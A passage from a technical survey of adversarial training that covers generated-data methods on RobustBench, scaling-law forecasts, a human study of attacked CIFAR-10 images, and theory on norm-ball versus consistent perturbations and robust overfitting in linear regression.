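The group also tried an attack that rotates an image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to about 10% of its size. Robust training did not lower clean accuracy against this attack, even without unlabelled data. Training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 73.9% robust and 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 0.2% and 94.6% for ordinary training. Robust self-training raised these figures further, to 75.1% and 95.8%. It could have undone the small gain in clean accuracy, because it keeps a model close to the ordinary one, and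 it partly undid such a gain in the linear example with a second parameter of 0.5. With a single random transformation per image, robust self-training raised robust accuracy from 67.7% to 70.9% and clean accuracy from 95.1% to 95.8%.

In the conclusion of the published paper, Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data would remove the cost completely.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated ones

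Later work replaced the unlabelled photographs with artificial images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used 100 million of them. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) used up to 50 million from a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Bunzel analysed, allows a comparison on one architecture, WideResNet-28-10 (the numbers describe its depth and width). The leaderboard tests each model against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and also lists a lower figure if some other attack has done more damage. The robust accuracies here are the lower figures:

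| Method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |

Carmon's method is the combination of robust self-training and TRADES that had 63.1% robust accuracy in the 2020 table. The attack in that table was weaker, so robust accuracies from different papers are only roughly comparable.

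Extra images, whether photographs or generated, also raise both robust and clean accuracy in a larger network, WideResNet-70-16. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported 57.14% robust and 85.29% clean accuracy without extra data, and 65.87% and 91.10% with extra photographs. Gowal's generated images gave slightly higher robust accuracy, 66.10%, but only 88.74% clean accuracy. With Wang's 50 million better images, the same architecture reached 70.69% and 93.25%.

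*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that Wang's method needs no additional real data to train the generator. The generated images still help, even though the generator learns only from data that was also available to the classifier. In the linear model, the labelled inputs alone give no information about the directions that matter. A generator can help only if its inductive bias fills in those directions correctly, which would explain why the quality of the images matters so much.

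Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of quality. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

to a loss that combines clean and attacked performance. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. With one of the better generators, the estimate of $E$ was 0.56, and for hypothetical perfect images it was 0.48.

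The formula suggested that Wang's best network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, up from 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on a mix of one real image to every seven generated ones, and it reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, still reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy.

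The fitted formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network and the training set. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. The paper's best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so this forecast extends the measured trend to almost a billion times more computation and could easily be wrong.

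### Robust and clean accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Bartoldson's network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. MeanSparse, whose 75.28% Bunzel reported, scores higher on AutoAttack, but a stronger attack has reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top models use generated data.

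How much clean accuracy these models still lose depends on the baseline. Bunzel gives an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% for a network related to WideResNet-70-16 and 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10. The leading model's 93.68% is about 2 points below these figures, down from a gap of 7.9 points in 2017. But the ordinary networks were trained without generated images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier of any architecture.

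One leaderboard entry, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, both higher than those of the leaderboard's ordinary WideResNet-28-10. It avoids some of the loss of clean accuracy by combining a robust network with a non-robust one, rather than by making a single network both accurate and robust.

The loss is larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far fewer images of each. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, even with 50 million generated images. Bunzel's baseline for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same task is 80.75%.

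Huang and colleagues (2026) add a loss that makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of a diffusion model. They report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than with generated images alone. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues add random noise to each image and then smooth it, during both training and testing. They claim second place on CIFAR-10 by AutoAttack score.

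That claim needs some caution, because random noise can hide a weakness from an attack without removing it. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness at test time for this reason. For a small network, the noise and smoothing raised robust accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24% under AutoAttack, but only to 62.36% under an attack that accounted for the randomness. Clean accuracy fell from 87.44% to 86.32%.

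### Attacks that change what people see

The predicted limit of 90% led Bartoldson and colleagues to ask whether people can still recognise the attacked images. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. On average, the people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25% less often than on the originals.

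The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the image had apparently become one of a different object. The others no longer showed anything clearly. All the changes were within the usual limit of 8 brightness levels.

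Standard perturbations are therefore not always consistent, and the usual assumption fails for about 7% of the test images. This figure may be too high, because only three people took part and some of the original photographs were already hard to recognise. It may also be too low. Consistency requires every change within the limit to preserve the label, but the study included only one change to each image, designed to fool a network. Nobody checked the 7,371 images on which the attack failed, and another change of the same size might well fool a person on some of them.

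Invalid images explain only part of the low robust accuracy. People could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, and without the invalid images its robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. If people were right on all the images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy under attack would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the predicted limit, but the attack was aimed at the network, not at people, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

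Even a few invalid images matter for the noiseless model, because an attack that produces one during training also creates a wrong label. Preliminary results in the same study suggest that attacks do produce such images during training, in which case Theorem 2 no longer applies. Robust self-training matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training for attacks of 1 or 2 levels, which should rarely turn one object into another.

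## Training against every perturbation within a fixed distance

The theorems above allow only consistent perturbations, whereas the usual attacks on networks use norm-ball perturbations. In linear regression, the two kinds lead to very different fits. A non-constant linear function changes within any ball around an input. If perturbed inputs keep their original labels, some of those labels are therefore wrong, even when they were exact for the original inputs. For the true parameters $(3,1)$, moving an input by 0.1 in any direction can change the true output by up to $0.1\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$.

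### A formula for the worst-case loss

In a linear model, the attacker's search has an exact solution. Let $r = y - x^\top\theta$ be the model's error on a training point. A perturbation $\delta$ turns this error into $r - \delta^\top\theta$. If the Euclidean length of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$, then $\delta^\top\theta$ can take any value between $-\epsilon\|\theta\|$ and $\epsilon\|\theta\|$. The attacker does most damage by using the whole range to push the error further in the direction it already has. The same reasoning works for other ways of measuring the size of an attack, and gives

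$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)^\top\theta\big)^2 = \big(|y-x^\top\theta| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

Here $\|\theta\|_*$ is the *dual norm*, the largest change in the prediction that an attack of size 1 can cause. For attacks limited by Euclidean length, it is the Euclidean length of $\theta$. For attacks that shift each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, like the usual attacks on pixels, it is the sum of the absolute parameter values. The early calculation by Goodfellow's group, in which an attack moved the output by $\epsilon m n$, is an example of the second case.

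The true parameters fit every label, but their worst-case loss is still $\epsilon^2\|\theta^\star\|_*^2$. In the two-parameter example, with the single training point $(1,2)$ and Euclidean attacks, the true vector $(3,1)$ has a worst-case training loss of $10\epsilon^2$. The minimum-norm interpolant $(1,2)$ has a loss of $5\epsilon^2$ because its norm is smaller. The wrong vector therefore has a lower adversarial training loss than the true one, at least when data are this scarce.

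### How much the fit shrinks with unlimited data

Suppose there are unlimited training points with exact labels, the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and $\theta^\star$ has length 1. The error $r$ then has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $D = \|\theta-\theta^\star\|$. Its average absolute value is $cD$, where $c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. Expanding the square gives the expected worst-case loss for Euclidean attacks:

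$$D^2 + 2c\,\epsilon D\|\theta\| + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

Among all vectors of a given length, the one that points along $\theta^\star$ has the smallest $D$. The best fit is therefore $a\theta^\star$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1, with $D = 1-a$. Minimising over $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{1-c\,\epsilon}{1-2c\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2},$$

with $a$ capped at 1 and not allowed to fall below 0. The fit is exactly the truth when $\epsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, half of the truth at $\epsilon = 1$, and zero from $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ upwards.

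| Attack size $\epsilon$ | $a$, exact labels | Clean error | Robust error | $a$, label noise of variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The clean and robust errors are for the model fitted to exact labels. The robust error of the true parameters is $\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon = 1$, adversarial training lowers the robust error from 1 to 0.90 but raises the clean error from 0 to 0.25. No amount of data can remove this trade-off, because the attacker can change the true output. When $\epsilon$ is below 0.80, there is no trade-off, since the true parameters minimise both errors.

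Shrinking the true vector by a small fraction $s$ reduces the attacker's effect on the prediction by $\epsilon s$, but it adds an error on ordinary inputs that averages $0.80s$ in absolute value. Shrinking is therefore worthwhile only if $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.80, which is the lower threshold.

Label noise removes this threshold. If the labels already contain random errors, a slight shrinkage makes the error larger on some points and smaller on others, and to first order these changes cancel. Because this shrinkage barely raises the average error but still weakens the attack, the fit starts to shrink at any positive $\epsilon$. With a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the fit also reaches zero at a smaller $\epsilon$, $1.25/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. In an experiment with noisy labels, training against weak attacks would therefore make the fit less accurate, which does not happen in the noiseless problem.

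An attack of size 0.80 is very strong, since it can change the true output by 80% of its standard deviation. The threshold can be much lower when the inputs vary less in some directions than in others. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives both thresholds for inputs with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$:

$$\epsilon_- = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j \theta_j^{\star2}}{\sum_j \theta_j^{\star2}/\lambda_j}}, \qquad \epsilon_+ = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2\theta_j^{\star2}}{\sum_j \lambda_j\theta_j^{\star2}}}.$$

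Between them, the fit is the solution of a ridge regression, $\theta_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\tilde\lambda}\theta^\star_j$, whose penalty $\tilde\lambda$ depends on $\epsilon$.

For example, let $\theta^\star = (1,1)$, with input variances 1 and 0.01. The lower threshold is then only about 0.11. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the fit is roughly $(0.94, 0.14)$, so the second parameter has shrunk almost to zero. A large second parameter helps the attacker as much as a large first one, but contributes little to ordinary predictions because its input hardly varies. Shrinking it therefore adds little clean error, and the total is only about 0.011.

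In the three-parameter example with consistent perturbations, the harm came from an error in the direction of high variance. With unlimited data, norm-ball training instead puts most of the shrinkage in low-variance directions, where errors add least to the test error.

### What happens during training

Sabelli's main subject is how stochastic gradient descent reaches these fits when it sees a new input at every step and the number of parameters is large. For Euclidean attacks on Gaussian inputs with exact labels, each adversarial update is on average the same as an ordinary ridge-regression update with a changing penalty and step size. The penalty is

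$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\epsilon^2 + c\,\epsilon/q}{1+c\,\epsilon q}, \qquad q = \frac{\|\theta\|}{\sqrt{\text{clean error}}},$$

and the step size is $1 + c\,\epsilon q$ times the nominal one. If training starts near zero, $q$ is small and the penalty is large. As the fit improves, $q$ grows, so the penalty falls and the steps get longer. At $\epsilon = 1$ with equal variances, the half-sized fit in the table has $q = 1$. The formula then gives a penalty of 1, and ridge regression with that penalty returns $1/(1+1) = \tfrac12$ of the truth, as it should.

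In ordinary noiseless regression, a constant step size below a fixed limit keeps bringing the parameters closer to their true values. At the true parameters every training error is zero, so the updates are zero too. Sabelli shows that no constant step size guarantees steady progress under adversarial training, even without label noise. The attacker can still make every prediction wrong by $\epsilon\|\theta^\star\|$ at the true parameters, so individual updates remain large and keep moving the parameters away, as they would with label noise.

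If $q$ settles at a finite positive value, the clean error also settles above zero. Sabelli assumes this convergence and supports it with simulations. The thresholds for the final fit hold in the limit of very small steps. A positive clean error after adversarial training with a weak attack may therefore come from the step size rather than the objective.

### Fewer points than parameters

With limited data there is another threshold, below which norm-ball training fits the original points exactly. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, consider $n$ linearly independent inputs and more than $n$ parameters. They prove that the minimum-norm interpolant minimises the average worst-case loss if and only if $\epsilon$ is positive and at most a threshold $\bar\epsilon$. For Euclidean attacks, their general formula reduces to

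$$\bar\epsilon = \frac{\|\hat\theta\|}{n\,\max_i|\beta_i|}, \qquad \text{where } \hat\theta = \beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n$$

is the minimum-norm interpolant written as a combination of the training inputs.

Adversarial training fits the data exactly when $\epsilon$ is small enough, whereas ridge regression does so only in the limit as its penalty goes to zero. In ridge regression, missing a label by a small amount $s$ adds only $s^2$ to the loss, which is less than the reduction from a shorter parameter vector. In adversarial training, the same miss raises the loss on that point from $(\epsilon\|\theta\|)^2$ to $(s+\epsilon\|\theta\|)^2$, an increase of about $2s\epsilon\|\theta\|$. The shorter vector reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2s$, which is smaller than that increase when $\epsilon$ is small enough.

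A single training point of length 1 with the label 1 gives the simplest case, which Ribeiro and colleagues also use. The best parameter vector is $a x$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1, and the square root of its worst-case loss is

$$(1-a)+\epsilon a = 1-(1-\epsilon)a.$$

This is smallest at $a = 1$, the exact fit, when $\epsilon$ is below 1, and at $a = 0$ when $\epsilon$ is above 1. At $\epsilon = 1$ all values of $a$ are equally good. The best $a$ therefore jumps from 1 to 0 as $\epsilon$ increases past 1, whereas a ridge penalty of $\lambda$ would give $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which falls smoothly as $\lambda$ grows.

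With more training points, the fit usually leaves the exact solution gradually, but there is still a sharp threshold at which it becomes exact. In simulations with 60 training points and 200 parameters, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while ridge regression's training error approached zero gradually.

The threshold can be very low if two similar inputs have different labels. Take the inputs $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1.1,1)$ with labels 1 and $-1$. The shortest exact fit is $(10.5, -20, 10.5)$, and the threshold is about 0.04. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ this fit has a worst-case training loss of about 155, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The example also contradicts the claim in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) that an exact fit is optimal whenever $\epsilon$ is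 below the smallest non-zero entry of the input matrix, which is 1 here. The 2023 theorem gives the correct threshold.

The theorem implies that adversarial training against a Euclidean attack with a radius below the threshold gives exactly the same parameters as ordinary training, so it neither raises the clean error nor makes the model more robust. In the three-parameter example, the only training point is $(0,0,1)$ with label 1, and the threshold is 1. Training against every perturbation in a ball of radius below 1 therefore gives the standard estimator $(0,0,1)$. A ball of radius $\sqrt3$ contains all the consistent perturbations $t(1,1,-1)$ from that example, but training against the whole ball gives the zero vector. Neither result is the augmented estimator $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$.

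On CIFAR-10, by contrast, training against even an attack of one brightness level lowered clean accuracy slightly. Noiseless regression with weak Euclidean attacks therefore doesn't reproduce the observed drop.

### When the attack changes the inductive bias

When an attack can shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, the dual norm is the sum of absolute parameter values, so below the threshold training selects the exact fit with the smallest such sum. This is usually a different vector from the minimum-norm interpolant, so even a very weak attack changes the fit.

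In the two-parameter example, with the input $(1,2)$ and label 5, ordinary training gives $(1,2)$. Changing the second parameter affects the prediction twice as much as changing the first by the same amount, so among the parameter vectors that fit this point, $(0, 2.5)$ has the smallest sum of absolute values. Adversarial training gives this vector for every positive $\epsilon$ below the threshold, which is 2 here. If the true parameters are $(3,1)$ and the variances are 1 and 10, adversarial training raises the clean error from 14 to 31.5, even though the labels are exact and the model still fits the training point. If the true parameters are $(0,2.5)$, with the same variances, it lowers the clean error from 3.5 to zero.

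This is closer to Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation for consistent perturbations, because the attack changes which exact fit training reaches. Here, however, the perturbed inputs keep their original labels, which are wrong for them. Below the threshold, the size of the attack again does not affect the final fit, unlike on CIFAR-10.

Preferring parameters with a small sum of absolute values tends to set many of them to zero. *Lasso*, a standard regression method, does this by adding a penalty on that sum. Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with lasso and ridge regression on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables to predict how far the disease had progressed. The coefficients from coordinate-wise adversarial training and lasso followed almost the same paths as the attack size and the penalty increased. Euclidean adversarial training resembled ridge regression,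 except that its coefficients became exactly zero at a finite attack size.

The resemblance comes from the middle term of the expanded worst-case loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + 2\epsilon\|\theta\|_*\,\frac1n\sum_i|r_i| + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

Suppose that all labels are positive, the inputs average to zero, and the parameters are small enough that no prediction exceeds its label. The errors are then nonnegative, and their average equals the average label for any such $\theta$. The last two terms depend on $\theta$ only through $\|\theta\|_*$, so minimising the loss is equivalent to lasso or ridge regression with a suitable penalty. Near an exact fit, this argument no longer holds for all parameter vectors. The middle term then changes as predictions move away from the labels, which produces the sharp threshold.

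Ribeiro and colleagues also predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes. With 1,000 genetic features, lasso and coordinate-wise adversarial training, each at its best setting, had clearly lower test error than the exact fit whose coefficients had the smallest sum of absolute values. With more features, the three performed similarly. With many features, that exact fit did better than the one whose coefficients had the smallest Euclidean length, so the change in inductive bias can help on real data.

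When labels are noisy, adversarial training has another advantage over lasso, which is that the attack size that guarantees a low prediction error does not depend on the noise level, whereas the corresponding lasso penalty does. This guarantee applies to predictions on the training inputs and does not help explain any harm from adversarial training when labels are exact.

### Whether norm-ball training prevents an exact fit

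Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, write that norm-ball training prevents a regression model from interpolating. Their appendix shows that by interpolating they mean reaching a worst-case training loss of zero, so the claim does not contradict the threshold theorem. Reaching zero is impossible for any positive $\epsilon$ unless all the labels are zero, because an exact fit to the original points still has a loss of $\epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$ and the zero vector does not fit nonzero labels. Ribeiro and colleagues require only that the model fit the original points, which is the condition for zero clean training error.

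Donhauser and colleagues also compare norm-ball training to a ridge penalty of $\epsilon^2$ with an additional term. This comparison is misleading below the threshold, because the additional term keeps the fit exact there. The comparison's usefulness for larger problems depends on how the threshold scales.

Consider independent standard normal inputs, exact labels and a true vector of length 1. When $n$ and $d$ are large, the coefficients $\beta_i$ behave like random draws from a normal distribution, and the largest of them is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times their typical size. Putting this into the formula for $\bar\epsilon$ gives

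$$\bar\epsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{d/n-1}{2\ln n}}.$$

With 200 training points and 1,000 parameters, the threshold is roughly 0.6. A similar calculation from Ribeiro's condition for the zero vector to be optimal gives a second threshold of $1.25\sqrt{1+d/n}$, or about 3.1. An attack with a size between these values produces a fit that has some nonzero coefficients but doesn't match the training labels exactly.

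If $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, the lower threshold approaches zero because of the logarithm. Donhauser and colleagues use this limit for their theorems, and in it any fixed attack eventually prevents an exact fit to the original points as well. But the threshold falls so slowly that, with five parameters per training point, an attack of size $\epsilon = 0.4$ has this effect only with hundreds of thousands of training points or more. For simulations with a thousand points, the finite-data theorem is the better guide.

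In 2020, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani derived the exact trade-off between clean and robust error in this large-scale limit, for attacks that may change the true output. According to Donhauser and colleagues, Javanmard and his coauthors found that Euclidean adversarial training, much like ridge regression, reduces the peak in test error that appears when the number of parameters is close to the number of training points. For independent inputs of equal variance, this peak comes from label noise. Without noise, the average clean error of ordinary training is $1-n/d$, which falls smoothly to zero as $n$ approaches $d$, so there is no peak for adversarial training to reduce.

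### A ball of consistent perturbations only

One could avoid wrong labels by removing every inconsistent perturbation from the ball. The attacker may then use any $\delta$ with length up to $\epsilon$ and $\delta^\top\theta^\star = 0$. Let $\theta_\perp$ be the part of $\theta$ perpendicular to $\theta^\star$. The attacker can now exploit only this part, so the worst-case loss is

$$\big(|y-x^\top\theta| + \epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|\big)^2.$$

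The true parameters $\theta^\star$ have zero loss. Any vector with zero loss must have $\theta_\perp = 0$, so it is a multiple of $\theta^\star$, and a single training point with a non-zero label fixes the multiple at 1. Training therefore recovers $\theta^\star$ exactly from one such point, whatever the number of parameters and however small $\epsilon$ is.

Donhauser and colleagues point out that training against all consistent perturbations amounts to telling the trainer the direction of $\theta^\star$. Listing these perturbations requires knowing which inputs have the same true output, and in a linear problem that knowledge determines $\theta^\star$ except for its scale. The result therefore doesn't show how well adversarial training learns from limited data. For this reason, Donhauser and colleagues train their regression models without perturbations and use consistent attacks only for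 testing.

The example by Raghunathan and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing the attacker only one consistent direction, $(1,1,-1)$. The direction $(0,1,0)$ is also perpendicular to $\theta^\star = (1,0,1)$. If the attacker could use it too, invariance would force the second parameter to zero, and the augmented estimator would equal $(1,0,1)$. Consistent perturbations therefore do harm only when the allowed directions change the fit without fully determining it.

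### When a trained model is open to consistent attacks

Consistent attacks are more informative as a test of a trained model. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, ask when such an attack can change a linear classifier's prediction. The true class depends on $x^\top\theta^\star$, and the predicted class is the sign of $x^\top\theta$. They count a perturbation as consistent if it leaves $x^\top\theta^\star$ unchanged. This is stricter than requiring the true class to stay the same, so their measure can miss some attacks that preserve the true class.

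For Euclidean attacks, a successful consistent attack on the input $x$ exists exactly when

$$\epsilon\|\theta_\perp\| \ge |x^\top\theta|.$$

The left side is the largest change in the prediction that a consistent attack can cause, and the right side is the change needed to reverse the prediction's sign. A model can be safer because its parameters point closer to the direction of $\theta^\star$ or because its predictions are further from zero. Multiplying all the parameters by the same number doesn't help, since it scales both sides equally.

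For standard normal inputs, the proportion of inputs open to such an attack is

$$2\Phi(\rho\,\epsilon)-1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|\theta_\perp\|}{\|\theta\|},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. When labels are noiseless, Vilucchio and colleagues prove a further relation: a consistent attack of size $\epsilon$ causes exactly the same robust error as an unrestricted attack of size $\rho\epsilon$. Its robust error is also at least $\rho$ times that of an unrestricted attack of the full size. If the model points exactly along $\theta^\star$, $\rho$ is zero and no consistent attack works.

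In high dimensions, limited data usually leave $\rho$ close to 1. For example, the minimum-norm interpolant fitted to 200 noiseless training points with 1,000 parameters has a squared length of about $n/d = 0.2$, and $\rho$ is about $\sqrt{1-n/d} \approx 0.89$. If the sign of the interpolant's prediction determines the class, a consistent attack of size 1 can change the predicted class of about 63% of inputs, although a typical input has a length of about 32. Keeping the true output fixed weakens the attack only slightly, since an unrestricted attack would have to be just 11% smaller to change the same share of predictions.

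## Why fitting the data perfectly can harm robustness without label noise

The minimum-norm interpolant in the last example fits every noiseless label exactly, yet an attacker can change its predicted class on most inputs. Neural networks also become less robust when they fit their training data too closely. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust test error of adversarially trained networks from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). On CIFAR-10 it fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first cut the step size. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end, although the robust training loss kept falling. They named this *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset they tried:

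| Dataset, with attack limit in brightness levels | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly too low because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best epoch, but that can hardly explain gaps of 7 to 23 points. With *early stopping*, which means using the network saved at its best epoch, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, for which Zhang's group had reported an error of 43.4%. TRADES had itself depended on early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6% when training ran to the end. Penalties on the weights and standard augmentations did no better than early stopping, and only extra unlabelled images sometimes did.

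Researchers were still looking for ways to reduce robust overfitting in 2025. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a generalisation of adversarial training that guards against changes in the whole data distribution. The paper reports that this method overfits too, and attributes the overfitting to ignoring the difference between the training sample and the population.

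### What label noise can do

The natural explanation is that a network learns the general pattern first and then the errors in the labels. When a model fits a mislabeled point exactly, it makes wrong predictions in a small region around it. Few ordinary test inputs fall in that region, but an attacker can move many nearby inputs into it. In the experiments in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), adversarial error rose sharply as the share of random labels grew, while clean error rose much more slowly.

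Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, turn this into a theorem about regression in general, including regression with neural networks. Their labels are $y_i = f^\star(x_i) + \xi_i$, where $f^\star$ is a smooth function and $\xi_i$ is a random error. An attacker may move each test input by up to $r$. Without any requirement to fit the data, the best achievable robust error has two parts, which Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, had worked out earlier. One is the ordinary error of learning $f^\star$ from $n$ points, and the other comes from the change in $f^\star$ over a distance $r$. A model that fits every label exactly has to pay a third part, which is on the order of

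$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i:\;\|x_i-x\|\le r}\xi_i^2\Big],$$

the largest squared label error among the training points within the attacker's reach. The attacker only has to move the test input onto the worst of these points.

More data makes this worse, because more training points come within reach. In one simulation with $r = 0.1$, the robust error of a method that fits the data exactly rose from 1.23 with 80 training points to 2.25 with 300. The error of a smoothing method that does not fit exactly fell from 0.19 to 0.12. Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, clean error rose by 14%, while robust error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. Robust error rose less when the network used all the available predictors. They attribute this to points lying further apart in higher dimensions, but the extra predictors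 also explain more of the fuel consumption, leaving less noise to fit.

When the labels are exact, every $\xi_i$ is zero and the third part disappears. Some exact fits are then as robust as what any other method produces, up to a constant factor. This is obvious in noiseless linear regression, since $\theta^\star$ fits the data exactly and no consistent attack affects it. But training usually ends at a different exact fit, which may be less robust than an inexact one.

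### A noiseless regression that overfits

Donhauser and colleagues show that this happens in noiseless linear regression, with ordinary training and consistent attacks of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$ at test time. Such an attack adds up to $\epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|$ to the size of any prediction error, where $\theta_\perp$ is again the part of $\theta$ perpendicular to $\theta^\star$. With $D = \|\theta-\theta^\star\|$ and $c \approx 0.80$ as in the previous section, averaging the squared error over independent standard normal inputs gives

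$$\text{robust error} = D^2 + 2c\,\epsilon\,D\,\|\theta_\perp\| + \epsilon^2\|\theta_\perp\|^2.$$

The clean error $D^2$ also splits into two parts. Let $p$ be the error along $\theta^\star$, the amount by which the fit is too short or too long in that direction. Then $D^2 = p^2 + \|\theta_\perp\|^2$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{robust error} = p^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,\|\theta_\perp\|^2 + 2c\,\epsilon\,\|\theta_\perp\|\sqrt{p^2+\|\theta_\perp\|^2}.$$

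Both parts count equally in the clean error. Under attack, the perpendicular part increases the error more, because it makes the prediction respond to input changes that don't affect the true output. An error along $\theta^\star$ doesn't have this effect, although it does increase the clean error, to which the attack adds.

The two-parameter example is small enough to follow through training. The true vector is $(3,1)$, and the only training point is $(1,2)$ with label 5. Let both input variances now be 1, and let $\epsilon = 0.4$. Gradient descent with the step size used earlier gives:

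| Step | Fitted parameters | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,\,0)$ | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | $(0.5,\,1)$ | 6.25 | 7.61 |
| 2 | $(0.75,\,1.5)$ | 5.31 | 7.28 |
| 3 | $(0.875,\,1.75)$ | 5.08 | 7.37 |
| limit | $(1,\,2)$ | 5 | 7.66 |

The clean error falls at every step, but the robust error is lowest at the second step and then rises, even though the data contain no noise. A ridge penalty of $5/3$ gives exactly the same fit as stopping at the second step, $(0.75, 1.5)$.

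Shrinking the exact fit slightly helps here because it raises the clean error only to second order, while it lowers the terms that depend on the attack to first order. Shortening the exact fit by a small fraction $s$ raises the clean error by only $5s^2$, since the exact fit has the lowest clean error of all vectors along $(1,2)$. The perpendicular part shrinks in proportion to $s$. With $s = 0.1$, the clean error rises by 0.05, while the terms that depend on the attack fall by 0.29.

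### The ridge result with many parameters

Donhauser and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 covers the limit in which the number of parameters $d$ and the number of training points $n$ grow in a fixed ratio. In an example with $d/n = 2$, the true vector $\theta^\star$ has length 1 and $\epsilon = 0.4$. The minimum-norm interpolant is the projection of $\theta^\star$ onto the span of the training inputs, which has half the squared length of $\theta^\star$. Its component along $\theta^\star$ is therefore ½, leaving an error of ½ in that direction. Its perpendicular part has squared length $\tfrac12-\tfrac14=\tfrac14$.

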